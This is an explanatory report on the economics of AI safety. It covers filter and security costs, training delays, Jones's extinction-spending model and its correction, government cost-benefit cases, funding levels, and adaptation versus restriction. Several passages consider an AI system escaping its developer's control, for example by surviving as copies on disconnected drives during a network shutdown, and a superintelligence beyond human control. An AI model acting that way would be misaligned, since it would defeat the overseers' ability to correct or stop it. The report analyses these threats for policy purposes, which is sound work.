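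A filter that isn't good enough can cost more than one that uses too much computing. Anthropic has put the general release of some newer models on hold until its filters improve, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If a model would earn $10 million a day in profit, a one-month hold costs $300 million, three times the redesigned filter's yearly computing bill in the table. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the filter, so a developer that cuts spending on security may lose much of the protection it paid for.

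### The price of delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model predicts Anthropic's delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

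The cost of a delay can be expressed per day gained:

*cost per day gained = (idle computing + lost profit) ÷ days by which dangerous capabilities arrive later*

The Carnegie Endowment's figure works out at about $14 million a day for one gigawatt of computing. It is for a new data centre that opens late, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of leaving a working one idle. The table assumes Anthropic had set aside one gigawatt for this training run. Both that amount and the lost profit are invented.

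| Assumption | Cost of six weeks | Cost per day gained |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the computing does equally useful work instead | $58m | $19–29m |
| All of it stands idle | $575m | $190–290m |
| All of it stands idle, and $20m of profit is lost each day | $1.4bn | $470–710m |

The results differ by a factor of more than 30, and outsiders can't tell which row is closest. They would need to know what Anthropic used its chips for instead, how much the next model would have earned, and how many customers will have moved to a rival by the time it is released. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't even confirm the original start date. Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and had warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and help competitors gain on it.

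Anthropic's share price doesn't show what it cost the company to delay training its latest AI model. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a set of global indexes, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

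Dividing the cost by days gained also leaves out the benefit Anthropic says it wanted. If its engineers use the six weeks to fix a security flaw that would have let someone steal the model weights, the delay could be worth its cost even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

Waiting before using a new model seems to gain more time than starting its training late. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The training delay would gain 2 or 3 days, so the rule could cost five to seven times as much and still be as good value.

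Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. A 60-day wait, closer to what Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by 126 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new model, but researchers can limit the delay by continuing to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result isn't independent support for Lifland's.

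A company that waits also loses ground to its rivals. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a US competitor wins the customers Anthropic loses, the competitor's gain offsets much of that loss for society as a whole, as happened when patients moved from an attacked hospital to its neighbours.

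If US companies delay, their lead over China may shrink by less than the length of the delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If all the leading US companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The argument is much weaker for a single company that delays while its American rivals keep releasing models that everyone can learn from.

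### Responses of last resort

If an AI system spread beyond its developer's control, governments might consider disconnecting networks or shutting down data centres across whole regions. Giving the order would cost little compared with the side effects. World output is about $114 trillion a year, assuming the same ratio to the US economy as in the cybercrime estimates. A shutdown that cut output by a tenth would cost about $31 billion a day, more than three times the added cost of the imaginary SL5 site.

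People would also die, because hospitals, water companies and food suppliers depend on networks. At the US health department's value of a statistical life, 10,000 deaths would add $141 billion to the cost. Some of those services might not restart cleanly. The volunteers who maintain Wikimedia's tools had that problem after a much smaller shutdown.

A government could still be right to order a shutdown. Suppose that a three-day shutdown costs $94 billion in lost output and that the AI system would otherwise do $10 trillion of damage. Leaving deaths aside, the shutdown breaks even if it lowers the chance of that damage by about one percentage point. It is hard to know whether it would. A copy of the system on a disconnected drive could start again once the networks came back, so the shutdown might have to last until someone had found every copy. Officials would also have to decide quickly,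 perhaps in response to a false alarm.

Preparing for a shutdown costs much less than carrying one out. Backup radios, paper procedures and practice at restarting services would reduce the cost of a shutdown and also help in an ordinary network failure. As with respirators, most of that spending would make sense even without AI, so little of it belongs in the incremental cost.

### Why companies spend too little

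AI companies have good reasons to protect models that were expensive to build, but IAPS and IFP both argue that they will spend too little on protection because they count only their own losses. For example, if a foreign government steals a model and uses it to attack power stations, the developer doesn't pay for the damage caused by the blackout.

An example with invented losses shows how large the gap can be. Spread over five years, the $8.9 billion of added cost at the imaginary data centre comes to about $1.8 billion a year. Suppose this lowers the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 5%, and a theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. The company would turn the investment down because it would save only an expected $750 million a year, although society as a whole would save an expected $7.5 billion a year. The company would pay willingly only if a theft cost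 it about $12 billion or more.

IFP warns that a company that spends heavily on security puts itself at a competitive disadvantage unless the other leading companies do the same. For example, if secure construction delays a data centre by six months, rivals can win customers in the meantime.

A company's security also achieves less if a thief can steal a similar model elsewhere. If two companies have equally capable models, each with a 20% yearly chance of theft, the chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is 36%. If one company cuts its chance to 5%, the combined chance falls to 24%, and if both do, it falls to about 10%. The second company's spending reduces the combined chance more than the first's, but neither company has much reason to spend first.

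Evidence from other industries gives the argument some support. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven sets of security rules in US industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Regulators or industry bodies introduced the rules because they believed market forces alone had not produced adequate protection. That belief doesn't prove underinvestment, and AI companies may differ from companies in these industries. Mitch and colleagues also expect government-enforced standards, the strictest option, to cost developers the most.

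Amodei argues that competition can improve safety too. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in them. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the SL5 draft. This suggests that the companies take the threat seriously, though contributing to a standard costs far less than meeting it.

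This pressure should work best for measures that recruits and customers can see, such as a published safety policy or a delayed model release. They can't easily check whether a company has shielded its server racks or vetted its night staff. Companies are therefore most likely to underspend on protections that outsiders can't easily inspect.

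## How much would a society be justified in paying?

An AI company's own losses are a poor guide to how much society would be willing to pay for protection. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much society would pay for protection against the threat that AI kills everybody, either because someone uses it to design a virus or because nobody can control it.

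Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins with Covid-19. The United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity. He argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if an AI catastrophe is at least that likely. The comparison gives only a sense of scale. Covid killed 1.3 million Americans despite the lost output, so the 4% doesn't measure what a given reduction in risk costs, and Jones doesn't claim it was the right amount.

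Jones's other starting point is the value of a statistical life, which he takes as $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, this comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. No defence removes the whole risk, so he built a model in which spending removes only part of it.

### Trading consumption against survival

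In the model, an average American divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*, and chooses *x* to maximise

*u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V*

The first term, *u(c)*, is the satisfaction the person gets from consumption now. The chance of extinction at the end of the period is *δ(x)*, *V* is the value of the life that would follow, and *β* discounts that value because it lies in the future. More spending on safety means less consumption now and a better chance of being alive later. The best amount is the one at which the last dollar reduces current satisfaction by as much as it raises the discounted expected value of future life.

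Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk along this curve:

*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)*

With no spending, the risk is *δ₀*. Spending can remove only a share *φ* of it, so even unlimited spending leaves *(1 − φ)δ₀*. Each of *N* people spends *x*, and *α* determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets *α* indirectly, by choosing the share *ξ* of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. If the danger arrives after *T* years, *αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ)*.

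| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Extinction risk without any spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that money can remove | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| V/u′(y) | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 ($10m) | 90–270 |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
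| θ | How fast extra consumption loses its value | 2 | fixed |
| β | Discount factor | 0.99 per year | fixed |
| W_F | Value given to future generations | 0 | fixed |

Satisfaction from consumption is *u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) ÷ (1 − θ)*. With *θ* at 2, someone whose consumption halves values an extra dollar four times as much, so giving up all consumption for safety is not optimal in the model. Jones sets *N* and *y* to 1, so *x* is a share of GDP. He also lowers the value of life to $7.5 million, because an average 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left after a decade. After discounting, the $7.5 million is worth about 120 years of consumption.

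With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk reduces optimal spending to 8.3% of GDP, and doubling it raises optimal spending to 23.2%. Optimal spending is 7.2% if a year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the removable risk and 12.5% if it would eliminate 80%, but it peaks at a level of effectiveness somewhere between those two, as in the Gordon–Loeb model.

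Nobody knows the true inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. He repeated this placing some value on future people, and again with a higher maximum risk.

| Simulation | Average best spending | Runs where the best spending is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ranges | 8.1% of GDP | 33.1% | 65.1% |
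| One future generation counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The minister Andrew Leigh cited these results in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He gave the baseline as more than 8% of GDP, but that figure is the average across the simulations, and the baseline is nearly twice as high.

### Ten years of spending against one year of sacrifice

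The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. On Jones's own figures, eliminating the entire 1% risk is worth only $100,000 per person, and the programme eliminates a third of that risk, which is worth about $33,000.

A smaller programme isn't worth its cost either. Only half of the risk is removable, and spending one year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, removes half of that. This reduction of 0.25 percentage points is worth about $25,000 per person. Even the first dollars, which reduce the risk most, return only about 42 cents each.

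The model still favours heavy spending because it seems to count the benefits of ten years of spending and the cost of only one. When Jones works out *α*, he treats *x* as a yearly amount that people pay throughout the period, so one year's GDP in total means paying a tenth of GDP for ten years. The risk falls in response to all ten payments. But the term for lost consumption, *u(c)*, appears only once, and Jones measures the value of life against a single year's consumption. At the best level of spending, his condition is

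*u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V*

where *u′(c)* is the satisfaction lost with the last dollar and *−δ′(x)* is the reduction in risk it brings. If people give up that dollar every year for *T* years, the left-hand side should be *T × u′(c)*. Treating the whole decade as one unit of time doesn't rescue the result, since the remaining life is then worth about 12 decades of consumption instead of 120 years, and the benefit shrinks by the same factor of ten.

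The table compares the two ways of counting, with every other input at its baseline. Jones published the first three figures in the middle column, and his equations give the rest.

| Extinction risk without spending | Best yearly spending, one year's cost counted | Best yearly spending, ten years' cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 3% | 27% | 2.7% |
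| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

Counting the cost ten times has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so 15.8% of GDP is the right amount to spend for a risk of 10%, not 1%. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. For spending to be worthwhile at a risk of 1%, the value of a life would have to be about $24 million, or spending a year's GDP would have to eliminate more than 80% of the removable risk. Of the 12 cases Jones tabulates, spending is now justified in only one, which counts a future generation.

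Counting the full cost changes the simulation results just as much. No spending is then justified for roughly 85% of the combinations of values in Jones's baseline ranges, compared with 33% in his results. If the risk can be as high as 10%, some spending is still justified for about half of the combinations.

Jones kept the same model and results in slides from August 2025. In one slide, he states that spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which is enough to expose the problem. He concludes the slides more cautiously, saying that it is "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. In the abstract of his 2025 book chapter, he still defends spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) repeats the 8% average and puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion.

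Two economists have published comments on the model. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questioned several of its assumptions in a set of slides (Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*), and Judith Chevalier compared it with spending on asteroid defence (Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*). Neither mentions the missing years of cost, so the corrected figures here are this report's own recalculation from Jones's published equations. He may have a reply to them.

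The correction doesn't show that spending on AI safety is a waste. Jones chose a 1% risk to be conservative. In a survey he cites, more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and at 5% the corrected model still yields spending of 8.3% of GDP a year. But the survey question covered long-run outcomes, including a permanent loss of human control that people might survive, so the 5% isn't an estimate of the chance of dying within ten years. Lashkari adds that the framing of such questions can bias the answers. The case for very large spending therefore depends on believing that the risk this decade is several times Jones's 1%.

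### A ceiling that depends on the defences

Jones assumes a value for the effectiveness of spending, *ξ*, instead of estimating it. In his baseline, $31 trillion would eliminate half of the removable risk, but he doesn't say what the money would buy. No past programme of that size offers a guide, and nobody has tried running a smaller version and measuring the effect.

The shape of the curve matters as much as its height. On Jones's curve, the first dollar does only a little more good than the average dollar across the first year's GDP spent, so if that average is poor, even a tiny programme isn't worth its cost. Real programmes may be very different, because a few good tests for dangerous behaviour, or a fix to a widely used safety filter, could achieve far more per dollar than a research grant made after many others have been funded.

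Jones's paper also contains a rougher formula that allows for this. It multiplies the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1% (he suggests at least 0.01%) by the risk and the value of life in years of consumption:

*safety spending ÷ consumption = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%*

Dividing by ten, to count every year's cost, gives 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year for the United States. A 1% risk therefore justifies spending either nothing or about $56 billion a year, depending on the assumed curve. The 1% is itself uncertain, and Lashkari puts two question marks beside the 0.01 in his slides.

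Break-even analysis does not require choosing a curve. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, every percentage point of extinction risk removed is worth $34 trillion. The table shows, without discounting, how much a ten-year programme would have to lower the risk to cover its cost.

| Yearly spending | Ten-year cost | Break-even reduction in the risk |
|---|---|---|
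| $1bn | $10bn | 0.0003 points (1 in 340,000) |
| $10bn | $100bn | 0.003 points (1 in 34,000) |
| $100bn | $1tn | 0.03 points (1 in 3,400) |
| $310bn (1% of GDP) | $3.1tn | 0.09 points (1 in 1,100) |
| $4.9tn (15.8% of GDP) | $49tn | 1.4 points (1 in 70) |

A programme costing $1 billion a year would be worth buying even if it reduced the risk very slightly. A programme costing 1% of GDP would have to eliminate about a tenth of a 1% risk, which is demanding but not absurd. The reduction required in the last row is impossible if the risk is only 1% to begin with.

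Society's willingness to pay for safety is probably much greater than what a government could sensibly spend today. Someone still has to design and price the defences. The physical biodefences in the RAND study would cost about $490 million a year, including storage and upkeep, and securing the hypothetical data centre would add $8.9 billion to the cost of one site. Even securing a hundred such sites, paid for over ten years, would cost $89 billion a year, well short of $310 billion.

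A government could also spend the money on slowing AI down, but the model is poorly suited to this case. It treats income as fixed, so it leaves out the growth and cures lost to a delay. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Jones studied this trade-off in 2024, asking what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth of 10% a year. If the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer, they should accept a risk as high as 33%. If it falls as fast as in the spending model, they should accept no more than 2%. But if AI would also halve death rates from disease, they should accept about 25%, even if the value of extra consumption falls faster still. Estimating what society should pay to slow AI therefore requires estimating how many lives AI would save.

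Lashkari also asks what a planner should do when people can't agree on the probability. One approach, which economists call ambiguity aversion, is to plan for the worst figure in the plausible range. A planner who took 10% as the worst case would again be justified in spending 15.8% of GDP, even after the correction. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of range, which the model doesn't determine.

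### Is extinction only the sum of its deaths?

Both of Jones's starting points come from threats that leave most people alive. Chevalier objects that people who pay to make their own cars safer may not be willing to pay the same amount per life to prevent extinction. Spending on car safety and Covid also mainly protects those who pay. If one country makes AI safer, everyone benefits, so other countries have a reason to let that country pay.

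She looks at what governments actually spend on the risk of asteroid strikes. The United States began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 it changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier generously puts the total cost at $3 billion and guesses that the work halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million, which removes 12 in a million over ten years. The implied value is

*$3 billion ÷ (340 million people × 0.000012) = about $0.75 million per life*

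That is a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses. If it reflected what people really want, the willingness to pay for AI safety would also be a tenth as high.

Low spending on asteroid defence probably doesn't show that people care little about extinction. Chevalier cites a survey in which only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not defend against asteroids. Voters can't easily tell whether a government is spending enough on a danger they have never seen, so low spending may instead show that the political system works badly. But her comparison is good evidence of what governments will do without a new reason to act. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence, and other countries spend almost nothing. Countries would be even more tempted to leave AI safety to others, because AI is also a source of profit.

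### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a conclusion similar to Jones's without relying on his curve. They list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, add up the cost, and compare it with the American lives the measures should save. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

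The probabilities come mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these give a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since at least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, an average American's chance of dying this way within ten years is about 1%, the same as Jones's baseline.

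| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biological preparedness, from the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | $176bn |
| A national network for detecting unfamiliar pathogens in water | $122bn |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | up to $10bn |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10bn |
| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8bn |
| Total | $320bn |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion and assume that the measures lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US transport department uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then apply a stricter test by assuming that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, still 1.6 times the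 cost.

They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. These calculations leave out foreigners and any catastrophe that kills fewer than 5 billion people.

Shulman and Thornley's calculation avoids one problem with Jones's. Analysts derive the value of a statistical life from very small risks, often about 1 in 10,000, and it is uncertain whether that value applies to a risk of 1 in 100. Shulman and Thornley's measures reduce each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800 for about $1,200 per person, which is much closer to the trade-offs people make when choosing safer cars or dangerous jobs.

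The assumption that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is the weak part of the argument. The authors defend this figure by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This restates the assumption without giving evidence for it. On the authors' cautious inputs, the programme breaks even at a reduction of 0.062 points, so it would not be worth its cost if the measures worked only half as well as assumed. On their favourable inputs, it breaks even at about 0.025 points, which leaves more room for error.

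Health economists would also object that the measures look less worthwhile by the standards applied to medical treatments. American researchers often judge a treatment by whether it costs less than $50,000 per year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley call that threshold outdated and calculate that, at $100,000 a year, the measures are worth about $412 billion, barely more than their cost. At $50,000 they would be worth about $206 billion, less than the full programme costs. A government that refuses expensive cancer drugs might reasonably ask why it should spend more per year of healthy life to prevent catastrophes.

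The list as a whole can also be worth its cost even if some items on it are not. The pathogen network would cost $10.4 billion a year to run, about 40 times as much as the two sequencing systems in the RAND study, although it would cover far more places. Replacing it with those systems would lower the total cost of the list to about $200 billion. The measures also overlap. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, safer research and early detection would each halve the risk from engineered diseases, from 1% to 0.5%. Once a government has paid for one, adding the other lowers the risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

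AI safety makes up 3% of the cost. With the cautious inputs, the $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. The argument gives fairly strong support for spending about $1 billion a year on AI safety, but much weaker support for spending hundreds of billions.

### The value given to future generations

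Neither argument so far depends on concern for people who don't exist yet. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, think they leave out the worst part of extinction. Trillions of people might live in the future, and extinction would prevent all of those lives.

Moral philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if future people never exist. On the total view, the aim is as much wellbeing as possible, so preventing a happy life from starting is bad in itself. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist aren't harmed. Someone with a person-affecting view can still think extinction terrible, because it would kill 8 billion people.

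Jones tests a modest version of the total view by adding one future generation the size of today's population. He values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of an average American. This raises optimal spending in his baseline from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. When the calculation is corrected to count all ten years of cost, optimal spending rises from zero to about 5%. On the total view, there is no obvious reason to count only one future generation.

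Shulman and Thornley see that as a problem because, if the future is worth trillions of lives, a government should accept almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk. It might have to cut pensions and medical care, or pay scientists to stop working on anything slightly dangerous, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists ask only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They argue that this would reduce the risk almost as much as the larger sacrifices would, because the best measures are cheap enough to pass and further measures would achieve much less.

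They make one exception, for projects such as refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild. A refuge does little for most people alive today, so it fails the usual test. But citizens may be willing to pay for it on moral grounds, as they do for wilderness they will never visit. If each American gave $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. This argument treats concern for the future as a voter preference, which will not satisfy people who consider it a duty.

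The choice of discount rate can determine how much spending seems justified without anyone noticing. A rate chosen for comparing investments over ten years gives strange results over five hundred. In the Giblin lecture, published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh observes that a 5% discount rate makes Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today.

### What anyone spends today

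The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of grant-makers, gives the most recent figures. The philanthropic funders it lists gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives to another.

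| Yearly amount | Size |
|---|---|
| AI safety grants, 2025 | $0.55bn |
| AI safety and governance in Shulman and Thornley's list | up to $1bn |
| AI safety grants expected in 2026 | $1.8bn |
| Private investment in AI in the United States, 2025 | $286bn |
| 1% of US GDP | $310bn |

The investment figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). American investors put more than $500 into AI in 2025 for every dollar of AI safety grants. Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety, as Jones recommends, would exceed what private investors spent on AI.

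Shulman and Thornley estimated that spending on catastrophic risks from AI was less than $100 million a year when they wrote. Donors now expect to give more each year than Shulman and Thornley asked the US government to provide. This weakens their argument for the next billion dollars only slightly, because the break-even point is so low. Ten years of giving at $1.8 billion a year would be worth the money for Americans alone if it reduced extinction risk by about 1 in 190,000.

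These totals exclude spending by governments and AI companies. Much of the companies' spending also improves their products, so even they might struggle to say how much of it they would cut if the risk of catastrophe disappeared.

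## How do cost estimates shape policy on advanced AI?

Governments and companies seldom set one total for spending on AI safety. More often they have to decide what to do about a particular ability, such as finding flaws in hospital software. They can let it spread and help hospitals protect themselves, restrict who may use it, or delay the models that would have it. The price and speed of defence affect that choice through an argument in five steps:

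1. Once one company has built a model with a dangerous ability, others can reproduce the ability for less money each year.
2. Restrictions therefore only delay its spread, and keeping them effective means watching more and more people.
3. Society can use the delay to build defences, which cost money and take time.
4. If the defences are ready before the ability spreads, and cost less than the damage they prevent, the restrictions can lapse.
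5. If the defences are too slow or too expensive, restricting the ability for longer, or not developing it at all, may be the cheaper choice.

There is good evidence that the cost of training AI is falling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If the cost halves every eight months, the rate given in the RAND study of AI companies' methods, an ability that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $125 million in two years and about $2 million in six. A regulator can monitor the few companies able to spend $1 billion, but would find it much harder to monitor the tens of thousands able to spend $2 million.

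Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* separates rules aimed at the most advanced models from rules aimed at a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models will keep needing enormous data centres, which governments can find. But a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, gets easier to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which an atomic bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

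### Will the defences be ready in time?

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before a dangerous ability becomes widely available, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare defences. Governments can lengthen this period by slowing the ability's spread or by forecasting the ability earlier.

The table uses invented numbers to show what a buffer is worth. Once the ability spreads, it adds $100 billion a year to expected losses until the defences are finished. Building the defences takes two years in every row except the last.

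| When the ability spreads | When work on defences starts | Months without defences | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | When the ability spreads | 24 | $200bn |
| After 9 months | When the ability spreads | 24 | $200bn |
| After 6 months | Now | 18 | $150bn |
| After 9 months | Now | 15 | $125bn |
| After 6 months | Now, and it takes one year | 6 | $50bn |

Restricting an AI capability for three more months saves $25 billion if people are already building defences against it. If nobody starts until the capability has spread, the extra months delay the $200 billion loss without reducing it. Finishing the defences three months sooner also saves $25 billion, so a government should compare the cost of restricting the capability for another month with the cost of finishing the defences a month sooner.

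Recent buffers have been short. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) reports that by early September, companies were already using Chinese models that had similar hacking abilities and that anyone could download and modify. The article gives no test results and may overstate the similarity, but it suggests a buffer of less than five months. Mozilla was able to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox in that time, but it is much too short for health care organisations, which take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability. Even on RAND's faster schedule, the respirators and air cleaners would take up to a year.

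Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation should complement restrictions. They group adaptation measures by when they act. In the hospital example, a society could make an attack harder to attempt or more likely to end in prison, stop the attempt from succeeding, or limit the harm once an attacker is inside. Climate policy also combines emissions cuts with adaptation, which accounts for 27% of climate finance according to an OECD estimate they cite.

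AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites road safety as an encouraging precedent for adaptation. It points out that British road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. The same history also supports the case for delay, since cars had been killing people for decades before deaths began to fall. Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive together.

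### Who pays?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more firmly against restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think restrictions can gain a few months at most, because rivals soon match the best models. To make restrictions work for longer, a government would need to license models, ban some downloads and perhaps control what researchers publish. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still make all these controls ineffective, leaving a society that had relied on them with no other protection. Better-defended hospitals and stricter screening of DNA orders would help wherever the threat came from.

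They call this far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, but they don't estimate the cost of either. Their main comparison is nuclear nonproliferation, which has taken decades of diplomacy and inspections but was probably still much cheaper than defending every city against a nuclear bomb. The comparison therefore doesn't show which approach costs less for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. Hospitals, water companies and taxpayers pay instead. A president can restrict a handful of companies with one order, whereas hardening a country requires money from Congress, cooperation between agencies, and action by thousands of organisations with other priorities. They give this as a reason why governments have neglected resilience. A government may find restriction easier to carry out even if hardening costs less overall.

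Restricting AI models also has costs for defenders. In June 2026 Anthropic took some models offline to comply with a US government directive. According to the news agency UNB, security experts objected that similar tools were available elsewhere and that the restriction could weaken American cyber defences. In July, 235 companies signed a letter defending openly downloadable models, arguing in part that thieves and careless users can defeat the protection around closed ones (summarised in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Many of the signatories sell or use such models, but their argument still involves a real cost. An estimate of what a restriction costs should include the flaws that defenders miss because they can't use the restricted model.

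Countries may have a selfish reason to pay for hardening. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that nations should judge their AI strategies by what remains after the cost of accidents and misuse. A country that gains $1 trillion from AI and loses $400 billion to incidents ends up worse off than a slower country that gains $800 billion and loses $100 billion. Both these figures and Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, but the reasoning appeals even to people who mainly want to win the AI race.

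### One gap in the defences

Hardening has to cover every serious threat before it can replace restrictions on AI models. Suppose five AI abilities each add $16 billion a year to expected losses, and restricting the models that have them costs $10 billion a year. Defences against four of the five would cut the expected loss from $80 billion to $16 billion a year. The government should still restrict the models, because the remaining loss exceeds the $10 billion cost of restriction. The four defences would still reduce losses when someone gets around the restriction.

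A filter that blocks only the fifth ability would solve the problem for a model that stays on its developer's computers, but not for one that people can download, since they can remove the filter.

The case for lasting restriction is strongest for threats that nobody can afford to defend against. The outdoor microbe in the RAND study is an example, because suits and shelters would cost tens of billions of dollars and might not be enough. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang favour tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner describes their reasoning that there are enough people who would attempt mass murder, and that one success could kill millions.

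Superintelligence may be another example. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned in November 2026 that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as quoted in Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). If they are right, no spending on hospitals or power stations would make such a system safe, and the only way to reduce the expected loss would be to make the system less likely to exist. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument for this reason. Although people have long experience of adapting to better weapons, they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

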